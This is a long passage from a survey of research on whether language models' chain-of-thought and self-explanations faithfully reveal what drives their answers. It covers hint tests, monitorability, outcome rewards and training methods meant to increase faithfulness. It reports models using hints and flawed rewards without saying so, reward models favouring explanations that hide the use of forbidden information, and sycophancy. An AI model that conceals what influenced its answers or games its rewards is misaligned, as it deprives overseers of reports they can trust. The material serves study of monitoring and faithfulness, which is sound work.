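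In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison on a much wider range of behaviour. They used AI agents to find odd responses to realistic prompts and test what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30. A model then had to judge whether an edit of this kind would change the behaviour.

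The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 such judgements about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and read only the original exchange, did at least as well as any of the trained models. On this evidence, the two small models had no useful information about themselves that an outsider could not learn.

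*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, and results differ even between tests of the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues report that Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage for self-prediction with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B when the question was whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Binder and colleagues had found no such advantage for hints with a different pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may first have to learn its general habits from the training examples before it can use any inside information. This takes little data with a single type of hint, but 24,000 examples may not have been enough for thousands of behaviours.

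## Chain-of-thought trained on final answers only

A model writes its chain-of-thought before the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, so it can use what it has written, and training on answers can change the text. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on such training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded correct answers and the right output format but ignored the content of the reasoning. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

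### How a reward for answers changes the text

During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt consists of reasoning and a final answer. A program gives the attempt a reward R of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simplified version of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, each attempt changes the parameters in the direction

(R − R̄) Σ ∇ ln p(w_t)

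Here R̄ is the average reward over all attempts at the problem, and ∇ ln p(w_t) is the change that would make the word w_t more likely. The sum covers every word of the attempt, including the reasoning. If two of eight attempts are right, R̄ is 0.25, so each word in the right attempts has a weight of 0.75 and each word in the wrong ones −0.25. A pointless remark in a right attempt has the same weight as the step that solved the problem.

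Reasoning text receives a gradient, unlike the lender's separate explanation head, but that gradient averages to zero if the text makes no difference to the answer. Suppose a lender's model writes either "stable job" or "good references" before each decision, and is right 90% of the time after either. One phrase may by chance precede more right answers in one round of training and become more likely, but the next round may reverse this. If the model is instead right 90% of the time after "stable job" and only 50% after "good references", it will learn to write "stable job" more often, even about applicants who have no job.

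Longer reasoning raises the same problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that several chains of thought can lead to a right answer, and that checking the answer doesn't show which steps were responsible. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports training a small Qwen model with rewards for correct answers and formatting. The model became more accurate, but it also wrote more about checking its work, even after it had written the right answer.

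*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding only final answers still favours logically correct reasoning. This is plausible if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often. Suppose half of a model's attempts contain sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 40% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.65. Weighting each attempt by its reward minus this average gives sound attempts an average weight of 0.25 and unsound ones −0.25. But a model that can answer without using its reasoning will be right equally often whether that reasoning is sound or not, so the reward favours neither kind.

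### Testing for unmentioned hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early version of the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with one of six kinds of hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Claude's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be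 longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions.

Chen, Benton and colleagues also measured how often models acknowledged hints during training with outcome rewards. Acknowledgement improved at first, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an early plateau. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. An outcome reward has no term for acknowledging a hint, so a model can learn to use hints without learning to report them.

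More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, and acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. They also depended on the scoring method, as three automatic ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

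Results also depend on which text researchers examine, since reasoning models usually write out their reasoning and then a separate answer for the user. In Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a program searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The search may have overcounted acknowledgements of the hint, because some keywords, such as "pattern" and "source", could easily occur in reasoning unrelated to it. It could also have missed acknowledgements that used other words.

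The hint test covers only causes that researchers have planted. The explanations from a lender's model could mention every planted hint and still omit a postcode that influenced the decision. Mentioning a hint also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning affected the answer.

### When outcome rewards make reasoning more informative

The early improvement interested researchers because nobody had trained for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, investigated when it occurs. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. It depends on both the monitor and the model, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains. Xiong and colleagues used another language model as the monitor and gave it the reasoning. Their score was

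(share of influenced cases detected) × (share of uninfluenced cases cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every case as influenced by a hint scores 0 because it clears none.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and a smaller DeepSeek model for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and formatting. The table shows average changes in monitorability for the two models. Instruction-following tasks require the output to meet constraints that a program can check.

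| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The later gains are measured from the best score in the first 300 steps. Choosing the best early score makes the early gains look larger and the later ones smaller, but it doesn't explain the differences between subjects. Adding instruction-following data after training on other subjects also helped. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.64, compared with 0.54 without any such data.

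As performance improved, monitorability rose for some combinations of model and subject and fell for others. In the smaller model, average monitorability was 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Allowing longer responses during mathematics training raised performance slightly but lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29.

To explain the gains, Xiong and colleagues first measured entropy, which is low when a model's outputs vary little. Models with lower entropy were usually more monitorable, perhaps because their reasoning had narrowed to fewer patterns. The researchers then measured attention between the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Monitorability was higher when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, but lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning.

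They therefore credit the gains mainly to narrower outputs and attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on the reasoning. A model that attends closely to a hint in the prompt may mention the hint in its reasoning and also use it directly to choose an answer. The reasoning would then name a real cause of the answer without helping to produce it. But these results are only correlations, and attention weights don't reliably show what a model uses.

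A more direct test gave a different result. The researchers altered the end of a reasoning draft, for example by changing its conclusion, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. More monitorable versions of Qwen3-4B tended to follow the altered draft more consistently. In the smaller model, this held for mathematics but less reliably for general questions. Greater reliance on the reasoning may therefore have contributed to the gains in some cases.

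### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured this reliance before and after training with outcome rewards. For their Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), they cut off the reasoning after k tokens and forced the model to answer at once. They compared p_k, the probability it then gave to its original answer, with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

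JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% wherever the reasoning stops, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

Their other metric is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). They deleted the final answer from the reasoning, then asked GPT-4o-mini to infer the answer, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, SR is closest to completeness as defined earlier, because it tests whether the question adds anything to the reasoning. The test is lenient because GPT-4o-mini can fill in missing steps.

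Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of problem, including geometry, small sudokus and manipulating number grids. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18, CIR ended below 0.1, which suggests that the answer was largely fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Both metrics rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Some of the reasoning had almost no content. For sudokus, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules but showed no deductions. On another number puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did somewhat better. Its SR generally rose during training, although its CIR was still close to zero on some tasks.

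The researchers then trained models to answer the same problems immediately, without writing reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than those that didn't. On tasks where either metric had ended high, writing reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The reward therefore seems to have left the reasoning text largely unconstrained on tasks the model could learn without it.

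Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both metrics had fallen close to zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions as if for a student, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. They then trained it with the usual outcome reward. The table gives approximate scores after this training.

| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
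|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

With more worked solutions, accuracy also rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The metrics kept improving during the outcome-reward stage, so the same reward that had produced empty reasoning from a different starting point strengthened useful reasoning here.

The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward, with the same weight as a correct answer, and needs no worked solutions. Adding either one generally improved both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also measured SR after removing any paraphrase of the question, and it still improved. A different causal reward, in *CRoS* (2026), still left most hints unmentioned but raised the share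 acknowledged to 34.0%, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative.

Neither CIR nor SR checks whether the steps are correct. One model trained with the SR reward had to find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It calculated that each possible pattern needed ten swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1.

### Right answers from invalid derivations

Faulty reasoning can also end in the right answer. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen on difficult competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. One problem was to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which happens to have the same area. An outcome reward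 gives this derivation the same score as a correct one.

Puduppully and colleagues measured how often this happens on problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. A valid derivation calculates each quantity from the right inputs, without arithmetic errors. The team trained models the size of GPT-2 on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones as well.

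The main model learned by imitating valid derivations, while others learned from partly scrambled derivations or from answers alone. None of the models was trained with an outcome reward. The table gives percentages.

| Operations | Right answers, valid training derivations | Share of these with an invalid derivation | Right answers, partly scrambled derivations | Right answers, no derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
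| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 74.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 43.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 17.7 |

On problems with 23 operations, nearly a third of the main model's right answers came with an invalid derivation. About half of these derivations contained no arithmetic or formal errors, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the mistake. Usually, a step used the wrong quantity. Some of these mistakes are harmless, such as when two quantities both equal 21 and the model uses one in place of the other. A wrong derivation can also reach the right answer by luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 is right about 15% of the time.

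This model was trained only on valid derivations, so an outcome reward didn't cause its errors. But such a reward would have reinforced every invalid derivation that ended in a correct answer.

Some evidence suggests that outcome rewards can make derivations worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small Qwen model on school mathematics. An outcome reward raised its accuracy from 33% to 54%, but the share of valid reasoning fell from 56% to 40%. They checked validity on only 45 problems, so the fall amounts to about seven problems and could be due to chance.

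Rewarding the model for each step that matched a reference solution raised accuracy to 64%, but only 22% of the reasoning was valid, partly because the model wrote long texts that often contradicted themselves. Rewarding steps one at a time does not ensure they form a valid argument. Giving the steps 90% of the weight and the answer 10% worked better, with 61% accuracy and 60% valid reasoning.

An argument's validity doesn't determine whether it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. A model may rely on a bad argument and report it accurately, or write a valid proof that had no influence on its answer. Puduppully and colleagues therefore don't present their results as a measure of faithfulness.

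### Tasks that require written steps

The task loss has more influence on the chain of thought when the model can't reach the answer without it. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use results only from earlier layers. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer.

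*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation it can do without readable intermediate steps. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,662 simple operations in a row, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Any calculation that needs a longer sequence must pass through the text the model writes.

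Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task that requires written steps. The input lists the links of two separate chains of points and names a starting point, and the model has to find the end of that point's chain. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this reliably in a single step once the chains are long enough. The proof assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed conjecture about which problems shallow circuits can solve.

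A transformer with only one layer can solve the task by writing down one point after another, but the outcome reward doesn't determine which route it takes. The researchers proved that a model can earn almost the full reward by following the links directly to the end, or by wandering back and forth along the chain for any length of time. Both texts can be faithful, because each point the model writes determines where it can go next. The mechanism is therefore still visible in the text.

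Ran-Milo and colleagues then studied a simplified one-layer model with a slight initial tendency to move forward. They proved that training it with an outcome reward leads to the direct route if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. Without such easy problems, the model's behaviour would hardly change even after exponentially long training. Training disfavours wandering because every extra step is another chance to jump to the wrong chain.

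An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on systems of equations had similar results. After training on problems of mixed difficulty, the model solved 96.2% of the hardest ones, compared with 52.9% after training on the hardest alone. In a version where each variable depended on only one other, another language model examined 100 correct solutions. In 98 of them, Qwen had traced the variables back to a known value and then calculated forward.

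A model may need written steps that people can't read. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, models without derivations answered only 24.7% of the 15-operation problems correctly. The researchers also trained a model on derivations in which they had shuffled the tokens of the first 30% of sentences into a meaningless block. This model learned to write such blocks itself, and none of its derivations passed the checks, but it still answered 74.9% of the problems correctly. Its text evidently carried useful information in a form that no ordinary reader could follow.

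These models had never learned ordinary language. Models that have are more likely to use words with their usual meanings, so *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts their written reasoning as readable when measuring depth. The researchers found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models but could increase greatly if models passed internal states forward instead of words. Their measure deliberately ignores any effect of later training on readability, so a model can have low depth and still write reasoning that is hard to understand.

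Reasoning can become less informative without a very large increase in depth. GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models in OpenAI's evaluations, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Yet Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A hard task also doesn't force a model to write down everything that influences its answer. Following a hint takes very little computation, and a model with direct access to the prompt can do it without writing anything. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability fell as logic puzzles became larger, perhaps because the models relied on hints when they couldn't solve the puzzle. A lender's model might need to write out a long calculation of an applicant's debts, but it could still use her postcode to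 decide a borderline case without mentioning it.

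## Rewarding explanations that predict the model's behaviour

Several research groups have turned the hint test into a training signal. The signal comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from human-written explanations, so it can penalise an explanation that is convincing but false.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps another model predict the answer to an altered question. Their method (CST) starts with pairs of inputs. In one version, each pair is a question with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and the same question without the hint. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most.

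The model in training answers both questions. A simulator, another language model, then reads the first question, the reasoning and the first answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second question. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right. CST doesn't train the simulator, so the two models can't develop a shared code. For related questions, Hase and Potts kept only pairs where the simulator's own answer to the second question differed from the model's, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer.

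Suppose a model answers B with the hint and A without it. If its reasoning supports B on the merits, the simulator will probably predict B without the hint too, and the reasoning fails. If the reasoning cites the professor's opinion as the reason for choosing B over A, the simulator can predict A. Reasoning that cites a hint that made no difference will also fail, because it will mislead the simulator.

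An untrained copy of the model then rewrites the failed reasoning to state the hint's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. This worked for nearly all failures with hints but only 70% to 80% of those with related questions, so for related questions Hase and Potts also sampled 16 responses to each first question to find more reasoning that passed.

Training makes the passing examples more likely and the failed ones less likely. For one passing and one failed response to the same question, the loss is

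−R ln p(passing) − 0.4 R ln(1 − p(failed) + ε)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the whole response, including the answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R is 5 if the reasoning changed whether the prediction was right, and lower if it didn't. After each round of training, the model answers the questions again, for up to six rounds.

Too high a weight can teach the model to follow hints more often, as well as to report doing so. Without the reasoning, the simulator rarely predicts that a hint changed the answer, so with a weight of 5, most passing examples are ones in which the model followed a hint. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of hints roughly constant in the larger models.

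CST does not try to stop models from following hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model reasoned that this was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it argued that the answer should be yes, wrote that it would adjust its response to "align with your perspective", and again answered no.

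### Large gains with hints, small gains without them

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, the simulator at first detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87% and wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Hase and Potts combined the two rates as in Xiong and colleagues' monitorability score, but took the square root of the product. The combined score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. A simulator that didn't read the reasoning did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

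The gains extended to subjects and kinds of hint that were not in the training data. A smaller model, trained on general-knowledge questions, improved by 47 points on medical exam questions. Training helped the larger of two Qwen models more. Both scored 35% on unfamiliar hints before training, but afterwards the 4-billion-parameter model scored 61% and the 235-billion-parameter model scored 70%. CST usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by only one or two points.

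Hase and Potts also tried describing the simulation test to the larger Qwen model and asking it to reason accordingly. These instructions raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. The model could evidently report some influences on its behaviour without CST, but usually didn't.

Rewriting was also more effective than rewarding only the model's own successful attempts. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b scored 78% after two hours of training, while pure reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach that score. On unfamiliar hints, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, perhaps because longer reasoning was more likely to pass, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

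Training on related questions raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points, and not always because of the reasoning. The advantage of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3.0 on questions about justice. But on law and everyday moral judgements, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, there was no gain.

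Another experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts put the hint only in the second question, so the model had to explain how it would react to a hint it had not yet seen. It learned to discuss one kind of hint, but had to guess which kind would appear, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator. A related question can differ from the first in many ways, so the model may not know which part of its reasoning to explain.

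Hints against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect, were difficult too. They changed the larger Qwen model's answers in 18% of cases, almost as often as hints in favour of an answer (22%). Training raised the score for hints in favour from 34% to 72%, but for hints against only from 53% to 57%. The model learned its training examples perfectly, so the difficulty was in generalising to new questions. Hase and Potts compare this to language models' known problems with negation.

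Training on hints also did not transfer to related questions, or vice versa. CST therefore seems to teach models to report particular kinds of influence rather than whatever affected an answer.

### Teaching models to admit to hints before reinforcement learning

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the effects of this kind of training last through a later stage that encourages models to exploit hints. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers. This imitates a flawed reward that a model can exploit by ignoring the task.

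Before that stage, they applied what they call verbalization fine-tuning. They looked for cases in which a hint had changed Llama's answer but its reasoning didn't mention this. Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the reasoning that Llama had written without the hint, so that it said the hint had led to the other answer. They trained Llama to imitate the edited reasoning. For comparison, they trained another copy to ignore hints. Both kinds of fine-tuning used only two kinds of hint, and the table gives percentages for five others.

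| Training before the flawed reward | Hint use admitted, before the reward stage | Hint use admitted, after it | Responses with unadmitted hint use, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 88 |
| Ignoring hints | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43 | 94 | 6 |

All three models learned to follow the hints at least 99% of the time, so training a model to ignore hints gave no lasting protection. The reward was the same for all three and depended only on the answer, but admissions became nearly universal in one model and stayed rare in the others. When Yu and colleagues trained on worked solutions first, the effect of an outcome reward also depended on the model's starting point. Turpin and colleagues' explanation is that a model that already discusses hints can more easily learn to exploit them by reasoning about them openly.

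However, the 94% figure is partly a product of the test. A model that follows every hint can be right every time by reporting influence whenever a hint is present. The researchers therefore averaged the share of influenced cases in which the model reported the influence and the share of uninfluenced cases in which it did not falsely report any. A model that always reports influence would score 50% on this measure. The average rose from 68% to 77% during the reward stage, then fell to 57% as the model began to report influence almost every time.

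The admissions also became less informative. Before the reward stage, most of them mentioned the hint and named the answer the model would otherwise have given. Afterwards, most noted only that there was a hint for a certain answer. Turpin and colleagues warn that teaching a model to discuss exploits might help it find complicated ones it would otherwise have missed.

Hase and Potts compared the two methods on gpt-oss-120b, using general-knowledge questions. CST raised their combined score by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. Verbalization fine-tuning uses a judge to check whether the text admits the influence, while CST requires the text to support a correct prediction. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a simpler reward for mentioning a factor if and only if it changed the model's decision.

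### Telling a reward model what caused the answer

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of a human judge. Rewarding explanations for pleasing a reader doesn't tie them to the model's behaviour, because the reader sees the explanation but not what caused the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found that this kind of reward can even favour explanations that conceal the cause.

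In one test, Ferreira and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to solve mathematics problems. Each prompt included a book of solved problems, which contained the solution to the problem being asked, and an instruction not to use the solutions. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the book, and lower scores to correct answers that mentioned using it. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each problem, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

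To address this, they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem and ran the model again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response disclosing that the model had used the solution. The reward model then scored the response, and they used the scores to choose good and bad responses for training. In a second test, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a person with a certain profession, without relying on stereotypes. For this test, they altered the prompt by replacing the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

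For the larger of two reward models, the table shows how often the model relied on the forbidden information without admitting it. In the third row, the researchers added the admission whenever the answer changed. In the fourth, they added it only if the answer changed away from the correct or stereotypical one.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
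| Admission after any change | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Admission after a change from the favoured answer | 23.6 | 12.3 |

The remedy worked well for pronouns but made little difference in mathematics. Unlike CST, it mainly discouraged the use of forbidden information. Ferreira and colleagues added the sentence whether or not the response already contained an admission, so an honest response earned little more reward than a dishonest one. A model can therefore give fewer unfaithful explanations after such training because it uses forbidden information less often.

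Like the hint test, all these methods also require researchers to know in advance which part of the input to change.

### Training on self-description

Researchers can avoid the search for hidden causes by putting a known cause into the model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each of whom had to make one kind of choice, such as which flat to buy. Each character gave a random weight between −100 and 100 to each of five attributes, and chose the option with the higher total:

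Σ w_i o_i

where w_i is the weight of attribute i and o_i is the option's value for it. Suppose a character gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height −40. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 then scores 40 on these two attributes, and one with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 36.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then estimated the weights the models were using from new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, could not guess them (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

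Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine for themselves, training also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore learned to do more than repeat preferences from earlier training.

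The researchers don't claim that the models inspect their own computations. Learning to choose like a character may also have taught the models to describe themselves as having that character's preferences. The estimated weights are only a summary of choices. Doubling every weight, for example, would leave every choice the same.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used training labels from inside the model. In one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its internal activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They trained an explainer to predict whether the output would change, and to what. In another task, the explainer predicted the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction about Qwen3-8B was entirely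 correct.

| Explainer | Replaced activations (%) | Removed hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually did in about half. Training made a large difference for both explainers, and Qwen explained itself better than Llama did.

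A third task suggests that this advantage comes from the explainer's similarity to the model it explains. The explainer received a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe which inputs activated it, such as city names. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, while two closely related models from the same family scored 77. Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, but this rose to 74 after the researchers aligned its internal representations with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

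Li and colleagues also kept the model they were explaining fixed and trained a separate copy to explain it, so the copy's explanations describe the original rather than the copy itself. Guo and colleagues' training on hints showed that a model whose answers drift during training may keep explaining its old behaviour. Li and colleagues advise checking such self-reports against experiments whenever the stakes are high.

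Training on many kinds of behaviour has been less successful. Karvonen and colleagues, who trained models to judge which edits to a prompt would change their behaviour, also tested whether the models' free-form explanations improved. They gave the explanations to five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate than with no explanation. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

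### Making consistency the objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency in general. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can't detect a conflict between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself. They propose a function φ that compares several responses and is, for example, 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they conflict. Training would then maximise

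(ordinary objective) + λ × (average of φ)

Suppose the self-explanation of a lender's model is that it refuses everyone with an income below $30,000, but it then approves an applicant with an income of $25,000. φ is then −1. Correcting the explanation or refusing the applicant would each raise φ to 0, so φ alone gives no reason to prefer one. Pres and colleagues regard both changes as useful, since changing the behaviour could make models meet their stated standards.

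A consistent model can still behave badly. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb", and says that it does. This is a poor policy, but the explanation is useful because it shows where the model will refuse too much or too little. A model could also satisfy φ by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so Pres and colleagues want to keep the ordinary objective alongside φ.

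*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a related risk on models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. Training for consistency reduced some of these habits, such as exploiting flawed rewards, but strengthened sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a coherent policy, so a model can follow it consistently. Pres and colleagues concede that consistency between behaviour and explanations doesn't by itself guarantee honesty.

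### Different rules, same reward

A reward for accurate predictions can distinguish two explanations only if they lead to different predictions on some tested input. Suppose a model would answer A to a question on its own. The table shows what it would answer under two rules.

| Prompt | Defers to professors | Defers to any hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | A | A |
| A professor favours A | A | A |
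| A professor favours B | B | B |
| A taxi driver favours B | A | B |

Suppose the model defers to any hint. When a professor favours B, it answers B and explains that it would have chosen A but always trusts professors. The simulator correctly predicts A for the question without the hint, so the explanation is rewarded. The true explanation, that the model would have chosen A but follows any hint, leads to the same prediction and gets the same reward.

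The hint pairs in CST are all of this kind, because the second question always removes the hint. Including many kinds of hint in the training data doesn't solve the problem. When a taxi driver favours B, the model can explain that it always trusts taxi drivers. Each explanation like this is too narrow, but it still passes because no pair replaces one kind of hint with another.

A pair that replaces the professor with a taxi driver would expose the false explanation, because the simulator would expect A from a model that trusts only professors, but the model would answer B. If one pair in a hundred were of this kind, the true explanation would pass every time and the false one 99% of the time. The average reward for the true explanation would then be only 0.01 higher, a difference that random variation in the model's answers could easily obscure. Other rules, such as deferring to any hint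 except one from a child, would still fit until a pair tested them too.

Even testing every possible prompt would not show whether some explanations are true. One model might work out its own answer and then replace it with the hinted one, while another copies the hint without considering the question. If they also agree on questions without hints, the two models give the same answer to every prompt. Suppose both later explain an answer by writing "I thought it was A, but I deferred to the professor". This explanation is true only of the first model, but it predicts both models' answers equally well.

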